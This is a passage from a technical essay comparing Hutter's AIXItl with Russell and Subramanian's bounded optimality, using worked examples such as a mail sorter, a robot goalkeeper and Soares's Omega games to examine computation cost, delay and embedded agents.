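Besides the computation required, Hutter lists three limitations of the vote. One is that a program may act well but be unable to justify its actions with a high claim. For example, a chess program might play brilliantly because its author tuned thousands of numbers by trial and error. If it can't establish how much reward to expect, it has to claim 0 and loses the vote to any weak program that can establish a claim of 1. Hutter doubts that a sufficiently complex program can produce good actions with no justification at all, but he accepts that its reasons may not translate into an estimate of V_ξ, at least within a reasonable time.

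Another is that programs have to continue strategies that others started. Hutter compares this to taking over from another chess player, which is usually difficult in the middle of a game but easy between games. He suggests that one program may displace another only between loosely connected episodes, since a program that took over in the middle of a specialist's plan would do badly. This protection can fail, as in the investment example, where B takes over after the investment because A's second claim is so low, even though B is much worse than A at continuing.

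The third limitation is that a valid program may have no proof of its validity within l_P bits, or no proof at all. For instance, a program may save time by relying on Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it. If the conjecture is true, the program may be valid, but step 1 will reject it unless a short enough proof of its validity exists.

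Hutter presents AIXItl as a first step towards a practical agent. He suggests replacing the blind enumeration of proofs with theorem provers, genetic algorithms or other search methods, but expects that removing the factor 2^l without losing universality will be very hard. Levin search, a related method, has the same exponential factor, but researchers have applied it successfully to a variety of problems, so he thinks a direct implementation of AIXItl might work in toy environments. He admits that he seems to have moved the problem of AI to a different level, but considers it progress that only computational questions remain.

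### Katayama's variants without fixed limits

A designer has to choose the limits l and t in advance, and may have no good basis for doing so. Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, avoids these limits by returning to a mixture of environments. He describes the environments in a language in which every program finishes, so the agent needs no time-out. One example is a typed lambda calculus, a simple formal language for functions, with rules that exclude infinite loops. The mixture still contains infinitely many environments, but long programs have so little weight that, after the agent has added enough terms, the rest can't affect the leading digits of the sum. Katayama proves that the agent can compute each action's value to any precision.

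The agent must also decide which value is highest, and as with AIXI, exact ties are the obstacle, because comparing two equal values digit by digit never ends. Leike and Hutter settled for an action within ε of the best. Katayama instead reduces the weight of each environment by a tiny random amount, for example at most one part in 2^64. If all rewards are positive, exact ties then have probability zero, and he proves that the agent reaches a decision with probability 1. AIXItl avoids this problem because every claim is a finite number that a program has already written down, and if two claims are equal, it can follow either program.

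Katayama's agent computes only as many digits as it needs. It runs the longer environment programs only when the shorter ones aren't enough to determine which action is best. If it has a deadline, it can choose at random among the actions still tied for best when time runs out.

Katayama calls this agent more powerful than AIXItl because its language can simulate any Turing machine with a time-out and has no limit on program length. But he describes AIXItl as limiting the length and running time of *environment* programs, which fits the mixture that Hutter rejected. In the vote that Hutter adopted, l and t limit the agent programs, while V_ξ still includes every computable environment. The larger class of environments therefore doesn't establish that Katayama's agent is better.

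Hutter's objection to the mixture also applies to Katayama's agent, which evaluates actions with the same exhaustive formula as AIXI. In chess, it would have to consider every line of play up to its horizon. Katayama acknowledges that the agent has to simulate the environment many times in each cycle, and that the time saved by skipping unnecessary digits is unpredictable. His theorem guarantees that, without a deadline, the agent eventually reaches a decision, but it puts no limit on how long that takes.

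## The two standards in common terms

Russell and Subramanian measure time in ticks and Hutter measures it in cycles, but both rank programs that have limited room and time. To compare their standards, suppose that every cycle lasts one tick. Let M be a machine that has room for a program of up to l bits and executes t steps per tick. The programs that AIXItl runs in each cycle are then roughly the programs that M can run.

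### Matching the programs, scores and beliefs

The match isn't exact, because M and AIXItl handle slow programs differently. Suppose a program needs 3t steps to reach a decision. On M, it outputs no action for two ticks and acts at the third. AIXItl stops the program after t steps, sets its claim to 0 and substitutes an arbitrary action. A programmer can remove most of this difference, because AIXItl's candidate programs keep their work from one cycle to the next. A slow program can count its own steps, output "no action" with a claim of 0 just before its time runs out, and continue in the next cycle.

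AIXItl's candidates must also output claims, which programs on M don't have to do. A program that uses all t steps to choose its action has no time left to justify a claim above 0. For a fair comparison, the designer would have to give the candidates extra steps for their claims.

The two standards' scores are easy to convert into each other. AIXItl's sum of rewards is one kind of utility function on histories. Conversely, if the agent's lifetime is finite, an environment can give the utility of the whole history as a single reward in the last cycle. The agent then perceives its score, which Russell and Subramanian don't require.

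The two standards use the same beliefs if the designer's set **E** contains every computable environment and each environment program q has the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)). V(p, M, **E**) is then p's expected reward under ξ from the start of its run. The weights add up to less than 1, but this doesn't change which program has the highest value. So M has a bounded-optimal program under Hutter's distribution, although finding it may require values of ξ that nobody can compute exactly.

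AIXItl is not that program, because it needs about 2^l · t steps per cycle and M executes only t. Its code may well be short enough for M, and with enough working memory M could run it, but it would produce an action only about once every 2^l ticks. If AIXItl's code appeared among its own candidates, AIXItl would stop it in every cycle for taking too long.

| | Bounded optimality | AIXItl |
|---|---|---|
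| What is maximised | expected utility of the whole history | claimed reward for the remaining cycles |
| Over what | all programs that M can run | programs within l and t that have a short enough proof of validity |
| Under whose distribution | the designer's | ξ |
| When the choice is made | once, before tick 0 | again in every cycle |
| Speed needed to run the result | that of M | about 2^l times that of M |
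| What is guaranteed | no program on M has a higher expected utility | no admitted program claims more after any history |

### Why one kind of best program exists and another may not

Hutter suspects that no agent limited to t steps per cycle is at least as intelligent as every other agent with the same limit. Yet every machine with finitely many programs has a bounded-optimal program. The two statements are compatible because Hutter's order of intelligence compares programs after every possible history, whereas bounded optimality compares only their expected utility from the start.

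Suppose an agent has to open a safe. A light on the safe is red with probability 0.7 and blue with probability 0.3, and each colour requires a different 20-bit code. M has room for only one code, and its programs have no way of finding a code they don't store. Program R stores the code for red and program B stores the code for blue.

| Program | Chance of success before the light comes on | After red | After blue |
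|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

R is bounded-optimal, though it isn't the best program after a blue light. No program on M is the best after both colours. A program containing both codes would be the best after both, but it doesn't fit on M.

Perfect rationality avoids this problem because it ranks agent functions. Any two agent functions can be combined into a third that acts like one of them after red and like the other after blue. Combining two programs in the same way takes extra memory, and usually extra time to decide which part to use, so the combined program may exceed the limits even if both originals are within them.

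AIXItl gets around the limits by running both programs. If each program makes a positive claim only after the colour whose code it stores, AIXItl follows R after red and B after blue, so it always opens the safe. It does better than the bounded-optimal program on M because it uses a faster machine with more working memory.

Being best after every history is an extremely strong requirement. In the last cycle of an agent's life, a program's expected reward depends on a single action, and for each possible action there is a tiny program that always takes it. To match all these tiny programs after every history, an agent in its last cycle must choose the action with the highest expected reward under ξ, as AIXI does. A program within the limits l and t can do this only if AIXI's choice is easy to compute. The requirement therefore brings back perfect rationality, at least in the last cycle. This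 argument applies to Hutter's order by expected reward, but less directly to his order by claims, because a program that always takes the same action can seldom justify a high claim.

Hutter's own reason is an analogy with prediction. For any given computable distribution, a universal distribution must give every sequence at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the computable distribution gives it. No computable distribution can do this. For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence whose next bit is always the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2^(−n), while another computable distribution predicts every bit with certainty. The proof doesn't carry over directly to a time limit, because constructing the sequence takes longer than running the predictor, so Hutter claims only that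 the agent may not exist.

In his 2012 survey, Hutter describes the general difficulty as finding notions of optimality that are strong enough but that some agent can still satisfy. Some agent can always satisfy bounded optimality on a finite machine, but the standard doesn't guarantee anything about what happens after an unlikely percept. A designer who cares about the blue light must put this in the utility function. If opening the safe after blue is worth 3 and opening it after red is worth 1, B scores 0.9 and R only 0.7, so B becomes bounded-optimal.

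### Is AIXItl asymptotically bounded-optimal?

A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal (ABO) if some constant speed-up k lets it do at least as well as every program on M. AIXItl needs a speed-up of about 2^l for the vote. Russell and Subramanian fix the machine, whose language is finite, before they consider environments of growing complexity. The longest rival program therefore has a fixed length l, so 2^l is a constant. As far as voting time is concerned, AIXItl can technically meet the definition.

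But AIXItl is not ABO if more complex environments require longer programs and its rivals can grow to match, because each additional bit doubles the speed that AIXItl needs. If an environment of complexity n requires programs of n bits, the factor is 2^n. Even if the length grows only like log₂ n, the factor is n, which eventually exceeds any constant.

With a fixed length, the set-up must still happen before the first action. If it happens after the clock has started, k must be large enough for AIXItl to check all the proofs in time. With l_P = 200 and a million steps per tick, fitting the set-up into the first tick requires a k of about 6 × 10^58. The definition allows this because k is still a constant.

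The designer could instead do the set-up before tick 0 and install the results, including a list of the admitted candidates. A list with one bit for every possible 30-bit program takes 2^30 bits, or 128 megabytes, about 36 million times the length of one candidate. The installed program would need far more memory than its rivals as well as a faster processor.

A faster machine cannot correct for misleading claims. In the earlier investment example, AIXItl earns 1 where program A alone would earn 10, and it makes the same choices on any machine fast enough to hold the vote. If A and its rival B were M's only programs, AIXItl would therefore not be ABO for any k.

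AIXItl would be average-case ABO under ξ if two conditions held. The first is that every admitted program claims no more than its expected next reward plus its expected next claim. AIXItl's expected reward is then at least the highest claim made in the first cycle. The second is that the bounded-optimal program for M is in the pool and its first claim equals its true expected reward. With both conditions, AIXItl on a machine about 2^l times faster than M does at least as well as the bounded-optimal program on M, and so at least as well as every program on M. The conditions are demanding, because the best program must have a short proof of validity and compute an exact claim in the time available. Hutter's Theorem 14 concerns only claims and doesn't establish either condition.

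The result would also hold only under ξ, and the designer may know more than ξ contains. Suppose the agent can open one of two doors and has no clue where the prize is, but the designer knows it is on the right. A program that always opens the right-hand door earns the prize. If ξ gives more weight to environments with the prize on the left, AIXItl may open the left-hand door, however fast it runs. Hutter suggests presenting such knowledge in the first few cycles, in any format, so that the agent can learn from it. The designer could also replace ξ with their own distribution in the definition of a valid approximation, so that the claims refer to the same expected utility as V.

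### Twelve days to sort a letter

A mail sorter shows how large the factor 2^l is in practice. Suppose that AIXItl controls a sorter like Russell and Subramanian's and has already completed its set-up. A letter arrives every 10 seconds on average, each candidate takes 1 millisecond to read a letter, and the machine runs the candidates one at a time.

| Length of the candidates | Number of candidates | Time to sort one letter | Letters arriving in that time |
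|---|---|---|---|
| 13 bits | 8,192 | 8.2 seconds | about 1 |
| 20 bits | 1 million | 17 minutes | 105 |
| 30 bits | 1.07 billion | 12.4 days | 107,000 |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 35 years | 110 million |

If letters arrived every 10 seconds, AIXItl could keep up with them only by limiting its candidate programs to 13 bits. With 30-bit candidates, it would need a machine about 107,000 times faster to keep up, or 2^30 times faster to sort each letter in 1 millisecond. A program that reads handwriting would need far more than 30 bits. Even a neural network with 1,000 connections, each either on or off, takes 1,000 bits to describe, and there are about 10^301 such networks.

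Running the candidates in parallel would take less time but would require a billion processors for the 30-bit case. Hutter still described AIXItl as "computationally intractable" in 2012.

### Who pays for finding the program

Bounded optimality doesn't count the computation used to find the best program, because the designer finds it before tick 0. AIXItl's vote is part of the agent's own computation in every cycle. With the mail sorter, we can compare the two amounts of computation directly.

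Suppose the designer tests all the 30-bit candidates on the same 1,000 sample letters to find a good program. At 1 millisecond per test, this takes 34 years. AIXItl also takes 34 years to sort its first 1,000 letters, because it runs every candidate on each letter. After that, the designer has a program that sorts a letter in 1 millisecond, while AIXItl needs another 12 days for letter 1,001.

The designer would probably want a larger sample. Russell and Subramanian mention standard statistical bounds for estimating the quality of a decision rule from examples. By such a bound, about 122,000 independent letters would be enough to measure the accuracy of all the 30-bit programs to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. The number of letters needed grows only in proportion to the length of the programs, because the designer can test every program on the same letters. Running the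 tests would still take over 4,000 years. Exhaustive search is impossible because of the number of programs, not a shortage of examples.

Repeating its work lets AIXItl choose a program after it has seen the letter, so it can follow one candidate for handwriting and another for print if their claims reflect what each does well. A bounded-optimal program has to make any such distinction itself, within the time it has.

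AIXItl also does not count all computation against the agent's limit. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes AIXItl's proof search as an offline phase that accounts for almost all of the work. In this respect, the proof search resembles the designer's search in bounded optimality, which also takes place before the agent's computing time is counted.

A designer doesn't always have to search exhaustively, since dynamic programming was enough for the simulated sorter. Russell and Subramanian expect learning to play a large part in finding more complicated designs, as in Theorem 7, where the learning happens outside the agent. They also speculate, without proof, that ABO designs will stay the same over a fairly wide range of machines and environments, provided the machines are neither too small nor too powerful. If so, one search could serve many machines, which would make a large initial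 search easier to justify.

### Programs that search while they run

One can object that bounded optimality hides the computation that intelligence requires by leaving the search to the designer. A partial reply is that M's language includes programs that search for better programs, as long as they fit in its memory. V counts any time they spend searching after tick 0, so the bounded-optimal program searches during the agent's life if doing so is worthwhile.

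For example, suppose the sorter comes with a program that reads a letter in 1 millisecond, leaving the machine idle for most of the 10 seconds before the next letter. A search routine could use this time to test 9,999 other programs on a stored letter. Testing all the 30-bit programs on that letter, as AIXItl does, would take 12 days, but the machine would keep sorting throughout. A program that stopped sorting to run the same tests would miss about 107,000 letters. If both searches led to the same improvement at the same time, the background search would rank higher under V.

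Interrupting the work to search can still be worthwhile if the agent lives long enough. Suppose the original program sorts 80% of letters correctly, and a search that takes as long as sorting 1,000 letters would raise this to 95%. If the machine rejects the letters that arrive during the search and gets no credit for them, it loses 800 correct results. It then gains 0.15 correct results per letter, so it needs about 5,300 more letters to break even. A bounded-optimal program for a sorter with a shorter life would not interrupt its work for this search.

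Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a more ambitious design of this kind. It starts with a program that contains both a way of acting and a routine that searches for proofs. The hardware executes one elementary operation per time step, and the environment can change while the program is searching. The machine rewrites its own code when it proves that making the change immediately has a higher expected utility than keeping the present code. Since the present code would continue to search, the comparison includes both the possibility of finding a better change later and the utility lost by waiting for it.

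In Schmidhuber's example, it is 8:00 pm, an agent's fridge is empty, and the shops close at 8:30. The agent has no time to work out the best route in detail, but it may be easy to prove that leaving now is better than staying hungry. The agent can plan the rest of the trip later.

The Gödel machine's optimality theorem applies relative to the machine's initial proof search and axioms. It doesn't show that the initial program is the best one the hardware can run. If the machine starts with a poor way of acting and takes years to find its first useful proof, it acts poorly for years. A different program might have avoided this, so a Gödel machine need not be bounded-optimal.

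The reply about self-searching programs therefore answers only part of the objection. V correctly accounts for a search that the agent carries out, but the designer still has to choose which searching program to install. Finding the best one is again a search over all the programs on M. It becomes easier only if some simple searching program is nearly as good as the best, and the definition of bounded optimality does not show that such a program exists.

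### A small factor and a huge constant

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, found a way to avoid the factor 2^l for problems with a formal specification. An earlier method, Leonid Levin's 1973 search, handles problems such as factoring, where a program can check a proposed answer quickly. It runs all programs in parallel and gives each one of length ℓ a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the time. A 30-bit program gets about a billionth of the machine's time, so the search takes about a billion times as long as running that program alone and checking its answer.

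Hutter avoids running so many programs by looking for proofs. Let p\* be a specification of the problem, such as a slow program that solves it. His algorithm divides its time among three tasks:

- It spends 10% checking possible proofs. Whenever it finds a proof that some program p always gives the same answer as p\*, within a time bound t_p, it adds p and t_p to a list.
- It spends another 10% calculating the time bounds on the list for the current input x.
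- It spends the remaining 80% running the program with the lowest time bound found so far. It does this for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps, choosing the program afresh each time, until a run produces an answer.

All the programs on the list provably give the same answer, so the algorithm needs no vote and can concentrate on the fastest. For any such program p, the total time is at most

5 t_p(x) + d_p × (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

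where d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x. The factor 5 comes from the doubling. By the end of a run long enough for p, all the runs together have taken at most 4 t_p(x) steps. This is the same factor of 4 as in Russell and Subramanian's universal program, and since the runs get only 80% of the machine's time, the total is 5 t_p(x).

The exponential factor is now in the constants. Finding a proof of 200 bits means checking all the shorter ones first, which makes c_p about 5 × 10^66 steps. The constant d_p is also exponential in the lengths of p and of the program that calculates its time bound. This matters little if the bound is a simple formula. But if the only way to get the bound is to run p and count its steps, the total time can be up to 5 + d_p times that of p. Hutter warns against trusting notation that hides constants, pointing out that 10^42 is equivalent to 1 in such notation.

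In *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, Chedid (2017) claims a bound of t_p(x) times a multiple of the square of the proof's length, without the exponential terms.

Hutter's algorithm comes closer to ABO than AIXItl does when the task is a well-defined problem and a late answer still has some value. M has finitely many rival programs, so c_p and d_p each have a largest value among them. If the rivals have proofs of correctness and accurate time bounds that are quick to calculate, these terms become small compared with t_p(x) on large inputs. A speed-up of 6 is then enough. The result doesn't cover rivals that are correct but have no proof, and it applies only to astronomically large inputs.

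### Whether the faster method works for interaction

The method extends to interaction in a limited sense. Hutter applies it to a program that receives a stream of inputs and produces a stream of outputs. The proof search doesn't depend on the input, so it can continue from one input to the next, and the large constant applies only once. In the 2003 exposition, Hutter cites this work as a way to avoid AIXItl's factor 2^l, but with an even larger additive constant.

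To use it, the designer needs a specification p\* of what the agent should do. AIXI can't serve as the specification, because no program computes it, so the list would stay empty. Mail sorting poses a similar problem, because there is no formal definition of which patterns of ink count as a 7. Hutter says that his theorem does not help with poorly specified problems.

The specification could be an exhaustive planner for a known environment. The algorithm would then find a faster program that takes exactly the same actions, but this program might still be far too slow. In chess, the fastest program that provably plays perfectly may lose every tournament game on time. A bounded-optimal chess program can settle for a slightly worse move that it finds sooner. Every program on Hutter's list must give the same answer as p\*, so the algorithm has no weaker answer to return if a deadline interrupts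 it. Schmidhuber notes that, unlike AIXItl, this algorithm cannot maximise expected reward.

He adds that Levin's search has a problem when an agent has only one life, because testing how much reward one program earns can take up that whole life and leave no time to test another. AIXItl avoids such tests by using the programs' reward estimates that can be justified in advance.

The designer could also use AIXItl as the specification, since AIXItl is computable. Hutter's algorithm would then search for a faster program with provably identical behaviour. If one needs only t steps per cycle, the factor 2^l can disappear, apart from the constants. But the theorem doesn't show that one exists. If every equivalent program needs 2^l · t steps, the accelerated version needs them too, and may take up to five times as long. It would also make the same choices as AIXItl, including following A into the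 investment and then B out of it.

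## Whether each framework treats the agent's computation as an event with consequences

A computer working out a move takes time, draws power, gives off heat and fills its memory with intermediate results. Its surroundings can also disturb the computation, for example through a power cut. A definition of the best agent may account for only some of these effects. Four tests distinguish these effects, and the table gives the answers for the two definitions in their original form.

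| Test | Question | Bounded optimality | AIXItl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Two programs give the same answers, but one gives them later. Can their values differ? | Yes | Not within the limit of t steps |
| Side effects | Two programs take the same actions at the same ticks, but one runs hotter or leaves readable traces. Can their values differ? | No | No |
| Interference | Can the environment alter the running program, other than by sending it percepts? | No | No |
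| Control | Can the agent represent its own computation and cut it short? | Allowed but not required | The candidates can, but AIXItl can't shorten the vote |

### What bounded optimality counts

An agent function gives an action for every tick, so a program that reaches the same answer three ticks later has a different agent function. The delay can lower the program's value, but not if the program only has to answer by a fixed deadline and still meets it.

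Two programs with the same agent function have the same value in every environment and under every utility function. In Russell and Subramanian's model, the next state of the environment depends only on its present state and the agent's action, not on how many instructions the program has executed.

Suppose the robot goalkeeper runs on a battery and faces a new penalty every 10 ticks. On 3M, the calculating program executes six instructions, dives, and then halts until the next penalty. A second program dives at the same moment but fills the other nine ticks with pointless arithmetic, at six instructions per tick, so it uses 60 instructions per penalty instead of 6. If the battery lasts 1,200 instructions, a real robot would save 200 penalties with the first program and 20 with the second. In the model, both programs save every penalty, because 3M runs at the same speed at every tick, whatever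 has happened before.

Interference is missing for a similar reason. The percept is M's only input from the environment, so the environment can give the program a false image but can't slow down the processor or erase a stored number. This matters because a program can ignore a percept it has reason to distrust, but not a change to its own memory.

Definition 6 does not require a program to control its own computation. The machine's speed and the penalty for delay are part of the designer's model, which determines each program's score, but the program need not contain either. The goalkeeper that dives left on M is bounded-optimal without any representation of its own computing. In other environments self-monitoring helps, as in the universal program for unknown deadlines, which checks after each component whether to stop. If such a check improves the score despite the time it takes, the bounded-optimal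 program will include one or something at least as good.

### Listing heat among the actions

The designer can fix some of these omissions without changing Definition 6, because the model leaves open what counts as an action. M returns an action at each tick, but the program need not choose all of it. The designer can define an action as a pair, such as "dive left, 6 units of heat", in which M fills in the second part from the number of instructions it has executed. The environment can then respond to the heat or drain the battery. The two battery programs now have different agent functions, and the wasteful one gets a lower score.

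A similar change lets the environment interfere with the agent's computation. M takes the percept as an input, so if the percept includes the processor's temperature, M can respond to it. For example, above 90 degrees M might execute half as many instructions or change one bit of the internal state. To let the environment rewrite the code, the designer can store the code in the internal state and reduce p to a short loader that runs it. M is still a fixed function, but it now describes a processor that slows down and makes mistakes.

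The repair works only for effects the designer thinks of. A designer who lists heat but forgets radio noise will get a program that is optimal only if its radio noise is ignored. The repair also changes some earlier results. The goalkeeper on 3M was perfectly rational, but it no longer is if heat reduces utility at all. This is because under the best agent function, the goalkeeper dives to the correct side and gives off no heat, and no program on 3M can do that.

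The problem is worse for asymptotic bounded optimality, because a faster machine may no longer be an advantage. Suppose the deadline for the three rules is equally likely to fall at any moment from 0 to 10 seconds, and electricity use reduces utility by 0.02 per second on M and 0.08 on 4M. The universal program runs until the deadline, which is 5 seconds on average, so on 4M its value falls by 0.40, from 0.5525 to 0.1525. On M, the single rule r₂ stops once it has an answer, so it runs for only 3.75 seconds on average and its value falls from 0.25 to 0.175. The universal program now does worse on 4M than r₂ does on M, so the guarantee that a factor of 4 is enough no longer holds.

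### Hutter's tapes

Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols on tapes. One tape carries actions from the agent to the environment, and another carries percepts back. On both tapes, one machine has to write a symbol before the other can read it, so the two take turns. Each machine also does its own calculations on a work tape that the other can't access.

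The action tape does not record when the agent wrote each action. If two programs write the same actions, the environment returns the same rewards, even if one takes a second per action and the other takes a million years. Only an infinite delay changes the rewards, because the environment then never reaches its next step and the agent receives no further reward.

The separate work tapes rule out side effects and interference. The environment can't read or change the agent's intermediate results, and nothing on either shared tape corresponds to heat. The agent can't read the environment's work tape either, so it has to infer what happens there from its percepts.

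Hutter deliberately separated data efficiency from computing time, and he calls this distinction one of the key insights behind his theory. It lets him ask how few cycles an agent needs to learn something, regardless of how long it computes in each cycle.

Hutter's model can represent simultaneous moves, as in rock-paper-scissors, by having the environment produce its percept without taking the agent's latest action into account. Neither player then sees the other's move before choosing, but deciding faster still gives no advantage, because each player waits for the other to finish.

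Hutter also notes that a robot with a body may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then suddenly stop, which leaves it too little time to learn that it should have recharged. He concludes that such a robot can't start from scratch and needs some built-in ability to survive. In his tape model, a flat battery means the environment gives no more reward, whatever the agent does. The agent's program keeps running, and the number of steps it executes doesn't affect how long the battery lasts.

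### Local and global synchrony

Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, call Hutter's arrangement *locally synchronous*. The agent and the environment each have their own time, and they connect only when they exchange an action or a percept. While one computes, the other stands still, so the agent can't tell whether the environment took a second or a billion years to produce the latest percept.

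In their *globally synchronous* alternative, the agent and the environment share a clock. Each is a Moore machine, a device with finitely many internal states that reads one symbol and outputs one symbol in every cycle. Each machine's output becomes the other's input in the next cycle. While an agent spends several cycles on a calculation, it keeps giving its last output, or a provisional one, and the environment reacts to that.

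Russell and Subramanian's model is globally synchronous in this sense. While a program is still computing, it outputs either no action or its previous action, and the choice can matter a lot. Suppose a delivery robot is driving at 1 metre per tick towards a wall 3 metres away, and needs five ticks to plan a new route. If it repeats its last action while planning, it hits the wall before it has finished. If it stops to plan, it loses five ticks. This default is part of the program, so V includes its consequences.

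Zimmermann and colleagues use the shared clock to separate adaptation from self-improvement. An agent adapts when it finds a better action for the same situation, and improves itself when it finds the same action more quickly. Under local synchrony, self-improvement does not raise the agent's score. On machine M, cutting the goalkeeper's calculation from six instructions to four would let it dive at tick 1 and raise its score from 0 to 1, whereas on Hutter's tapes it would score 1 either way.

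A shared clock also constrains the environment, which can no longer take more and more time to produce each percept. Zimmermann and Cremers had earlier outlined how universal prediction becomes computable under this condition. A likely reason is that the condition removes AIXI's main difficulty, which is telling slow environment programs from ones that will never answer. If every percept is due at a fixed tick, any program that misses the tick is ruled out.

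Unlike bounded optimality, their standard for a good agent is based on how far it falls short of the best agent for each environment. A *Gödel agent* is one whose largest shortfall is as small as possible, so the designer doesn't need probabilities for the environments. At least one exists whenever there are finitely many agents and the scores have upper and lower limits. In a preliminary simulation with 500 random environments, the smallest worst-case shortfall decreased as the agents had more internal states, though each extra state helped less than the one before. The simulation varied the agents' memory and used a fixed set of environments, so it provides little evidence about the trade-off between speed and quality. Sharing a clock doesn't add side effects or interference either, because the environment still receives only the agent's output symbol.

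### A time limit without a clock

AIXItl keeps Hutter's tapes and adds a limit of t steps per cycle for each candidate program. If t is 1,000, a candidate that answers after 10 steps has no advantage over one that takes all 1,000 and gives the same actions and claims. If a candidate needs 1,001 steps, AIXItl discards both its claim and its chosen action.

AIXItl's time limit t resembles a fixed deadline, but the designer chooses it in advance, and it stays the same whether the agent is facing a penalty or planning next year's budget. The goalkeeper has to act by tick 1 because the ball crosses the line at tick 2. In AIXItl, the environment doesn't change while the agent computes, so if t is 1,000 steps, the agent would face the same situation after step 1,001.

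The best defence of AIXItl is that its cycles can serve as clock ticks. Hutter's definitions allow the environment to change in every cycle, even if the agent's action is "wait". A candidate that needs more than t steps can output "wait" until it has finished, and its reward will reflect what happened in the meantime.

Suppose an agent can leave at once for its destination by a familiar but longer route, for a reward of 6, or first work out the best route, for a reward of 10. Each cycle of waiting reduces the reward by 1. For simplicity, let ξ give all its weight to this environment.

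| Cycles needed to find the best route | Reward for waiting | Reward for leaving now | AIXItl's choice if the claims are exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 6 | wait |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | leave |

Bounded optimality would favour these choices with the same two programs. A slow candidate remains valid only if it subtracts what it loses through its own delay from the value it claims, so to this extent AIXItl passes the delay test.

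The penalty kick shows a limit to the defence. Suppose one cycle equals one tick and t = 2, ignoring the steps needed for claims. The calculating goalkeeper dives in cycle 2, which is too late, so it can claim only 0. The program that always dives left saves half of all penalties, but it can't validly claim ½, because the history already contains the image of the ball when it dives. If the image shows the ball going right, diving left earns nothing. The program has no time to find out what the image shows, so it has to claim 0 whichever way the ball goes. The two programs tie in the vote, and AIXItl may follow the one that dives too late. Bounded optimality prefers the program that always dives left, because it values that program at its average of ½.

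Validity thus doesn't allow for uncertainty that comes only from a lack of computing time. A candidate may average over facts that can't be worked out from the history, but not over facts that it could work out from the history with more time.

### The time taken by the vote

Even where the claims reflect delay correctly, they cover only the candidates' own delays. The model counts each vote as one cycle, however long it takes. On a machine that executes a billion steps per second, a vote with l = 20 and t = 1,000 takes roughly one second, about twice as long as a hard penalty kick takes to reach the goal. With l = 30 and the same t, the vote takes 18 minutes.

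AIXItl could learn that its cycles are slow. If every percept included the time of day, the clock would jump ahead by a second between percepts, and candidates that allowed for this would make better decisions. They might move the goalkeeper to a good position before the kick, or start a faster device that handles the dive. ξ contains environments that change this much in each cycle, so AIXItl can represent the jumps and plan around them. But it represents them as a property of its environment rather than an effect of its own computation.

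AIXItl's action tape leads only to the environment, so no output can shorten the vote. A candidate that finishes in 10 steps instead of 1,000 shortens the vote by about a millionth and gets no credit for it. An action could speed up the hardware, for instance by installing a better processor, and AIXItl might learn from the clock that this helps, but it would still have to execute the same billion steps. An AIXItl candidate can stop its own run but not the vote, whereas a bounded-optimal program can include an instruction to stop thinking.

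### Opponents that inspect the machine

In 2014 Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described two games in which AIXItl does badly because the environment can observe the agent's computation. Both involve a robot named Rob and an opponent named Omega.

In one game, Rob carries cargo worth $1 and Omega carries cargo worth $100. Omega will trade if it is sure that Rob will drop his cargo. Omega can't simulate a program as large as AIXItl, so it looks at the first eight registers of Rob's memory and trades only if they contain a short, simple program that is certain to drop the cargo. A small hand-written program can pass this inspection, but AIXItl fails it no matter how large it is or how often it plays, because it controls only the output register and its own code occupies the others.

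In the other game, Rob can cooperate with Omega or exploit it, but working out how to exploit it takes a lot of computing. Omega measures Rob's temperature and defects if he heats up. Rob gets 2 if both cooperate, 3 if he exploits a cooperating Omega, and 1 whenever Omega defects.

| What Rob does | Temperature | Omega's move | Rob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates without calculating | cool | cooperates | 2 |
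| Calculates, then cooperates | hot | defects | 1 |
| Calculates, then exploits | hot | defects | 1 |

AIXItl holds its whole vote before every move, so it always heats up and gets 1.

Bounded optimality in its original form can't represent this game either. If the two cooperating programs act at the same tick, they have the same agent function and therefore the same value. Once the designer lists heat among the actions, the cool program is worth 2 and the hot one 1, so the bounded-optimal program stays cool. The same change doesn't help AIXItl. A candidate that cooperates without calculating may win the vote, but by then AIXItl has run all the other candidates and generated the heat. Adding the temperature to its percepts lets it learn why Omega always defects, but doesn't let it avoid the heat.

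Neither game contradicts Hutter's Theorem 14, which compares the claims of programs that exchange symbols with a separate environment. Soares concluded that AIXItl's superiority over other programs of limited length and time doesn't extend to machines that are part of the world they act in.

### Objections and replies

Some critics blamed the robot's wiring, arguing that AIXItl could write the program Omega wants to see if its output were connected to all the registers. Soares replied that the result would no longer be AIXItl. Proofs about AIXItl assume that the same procedure runs in every cycle, and nobody knows which of them hold for a machine that can overwrite that procedure. Another critic expected such a machine to overwrite itself with something useless long before it learned the rules, and pointed out that the hand-written program wins because its programmer already knew them. This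 is a fair objection to comparing a specialist with a general learner, but it is weaker against bounded optimality, which allows the designer to put such knowledge into the program.

A more careful proposal protects AIXItl from its own output. In each cycle, AIXItl writes a complete program for the robot. The machine saves a backup of AIXItl, runs the new program in a language in which every program halts, and reloads the backup. AIXItl can now fill the eight registers as Omega requires. The proposal seems to solve the trading game as long as nothing damages the backup, which AIXItl doesn't control. It doesn't solve the game with heat, because AIXItl still holds a full vote before it writes each program.

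Critics also objected that people can't will their brains to stop giving off heat. Soares answered that a human limitation is no reason to exclude the game from a standard for ideal agents. People can also cool themselves in other ways, such as taking an ice bath. Similarly, AIXItl could learn to use a cooling system if one of its outputs switched the system on. The cooling would hide the vote from Omega without shortening it.

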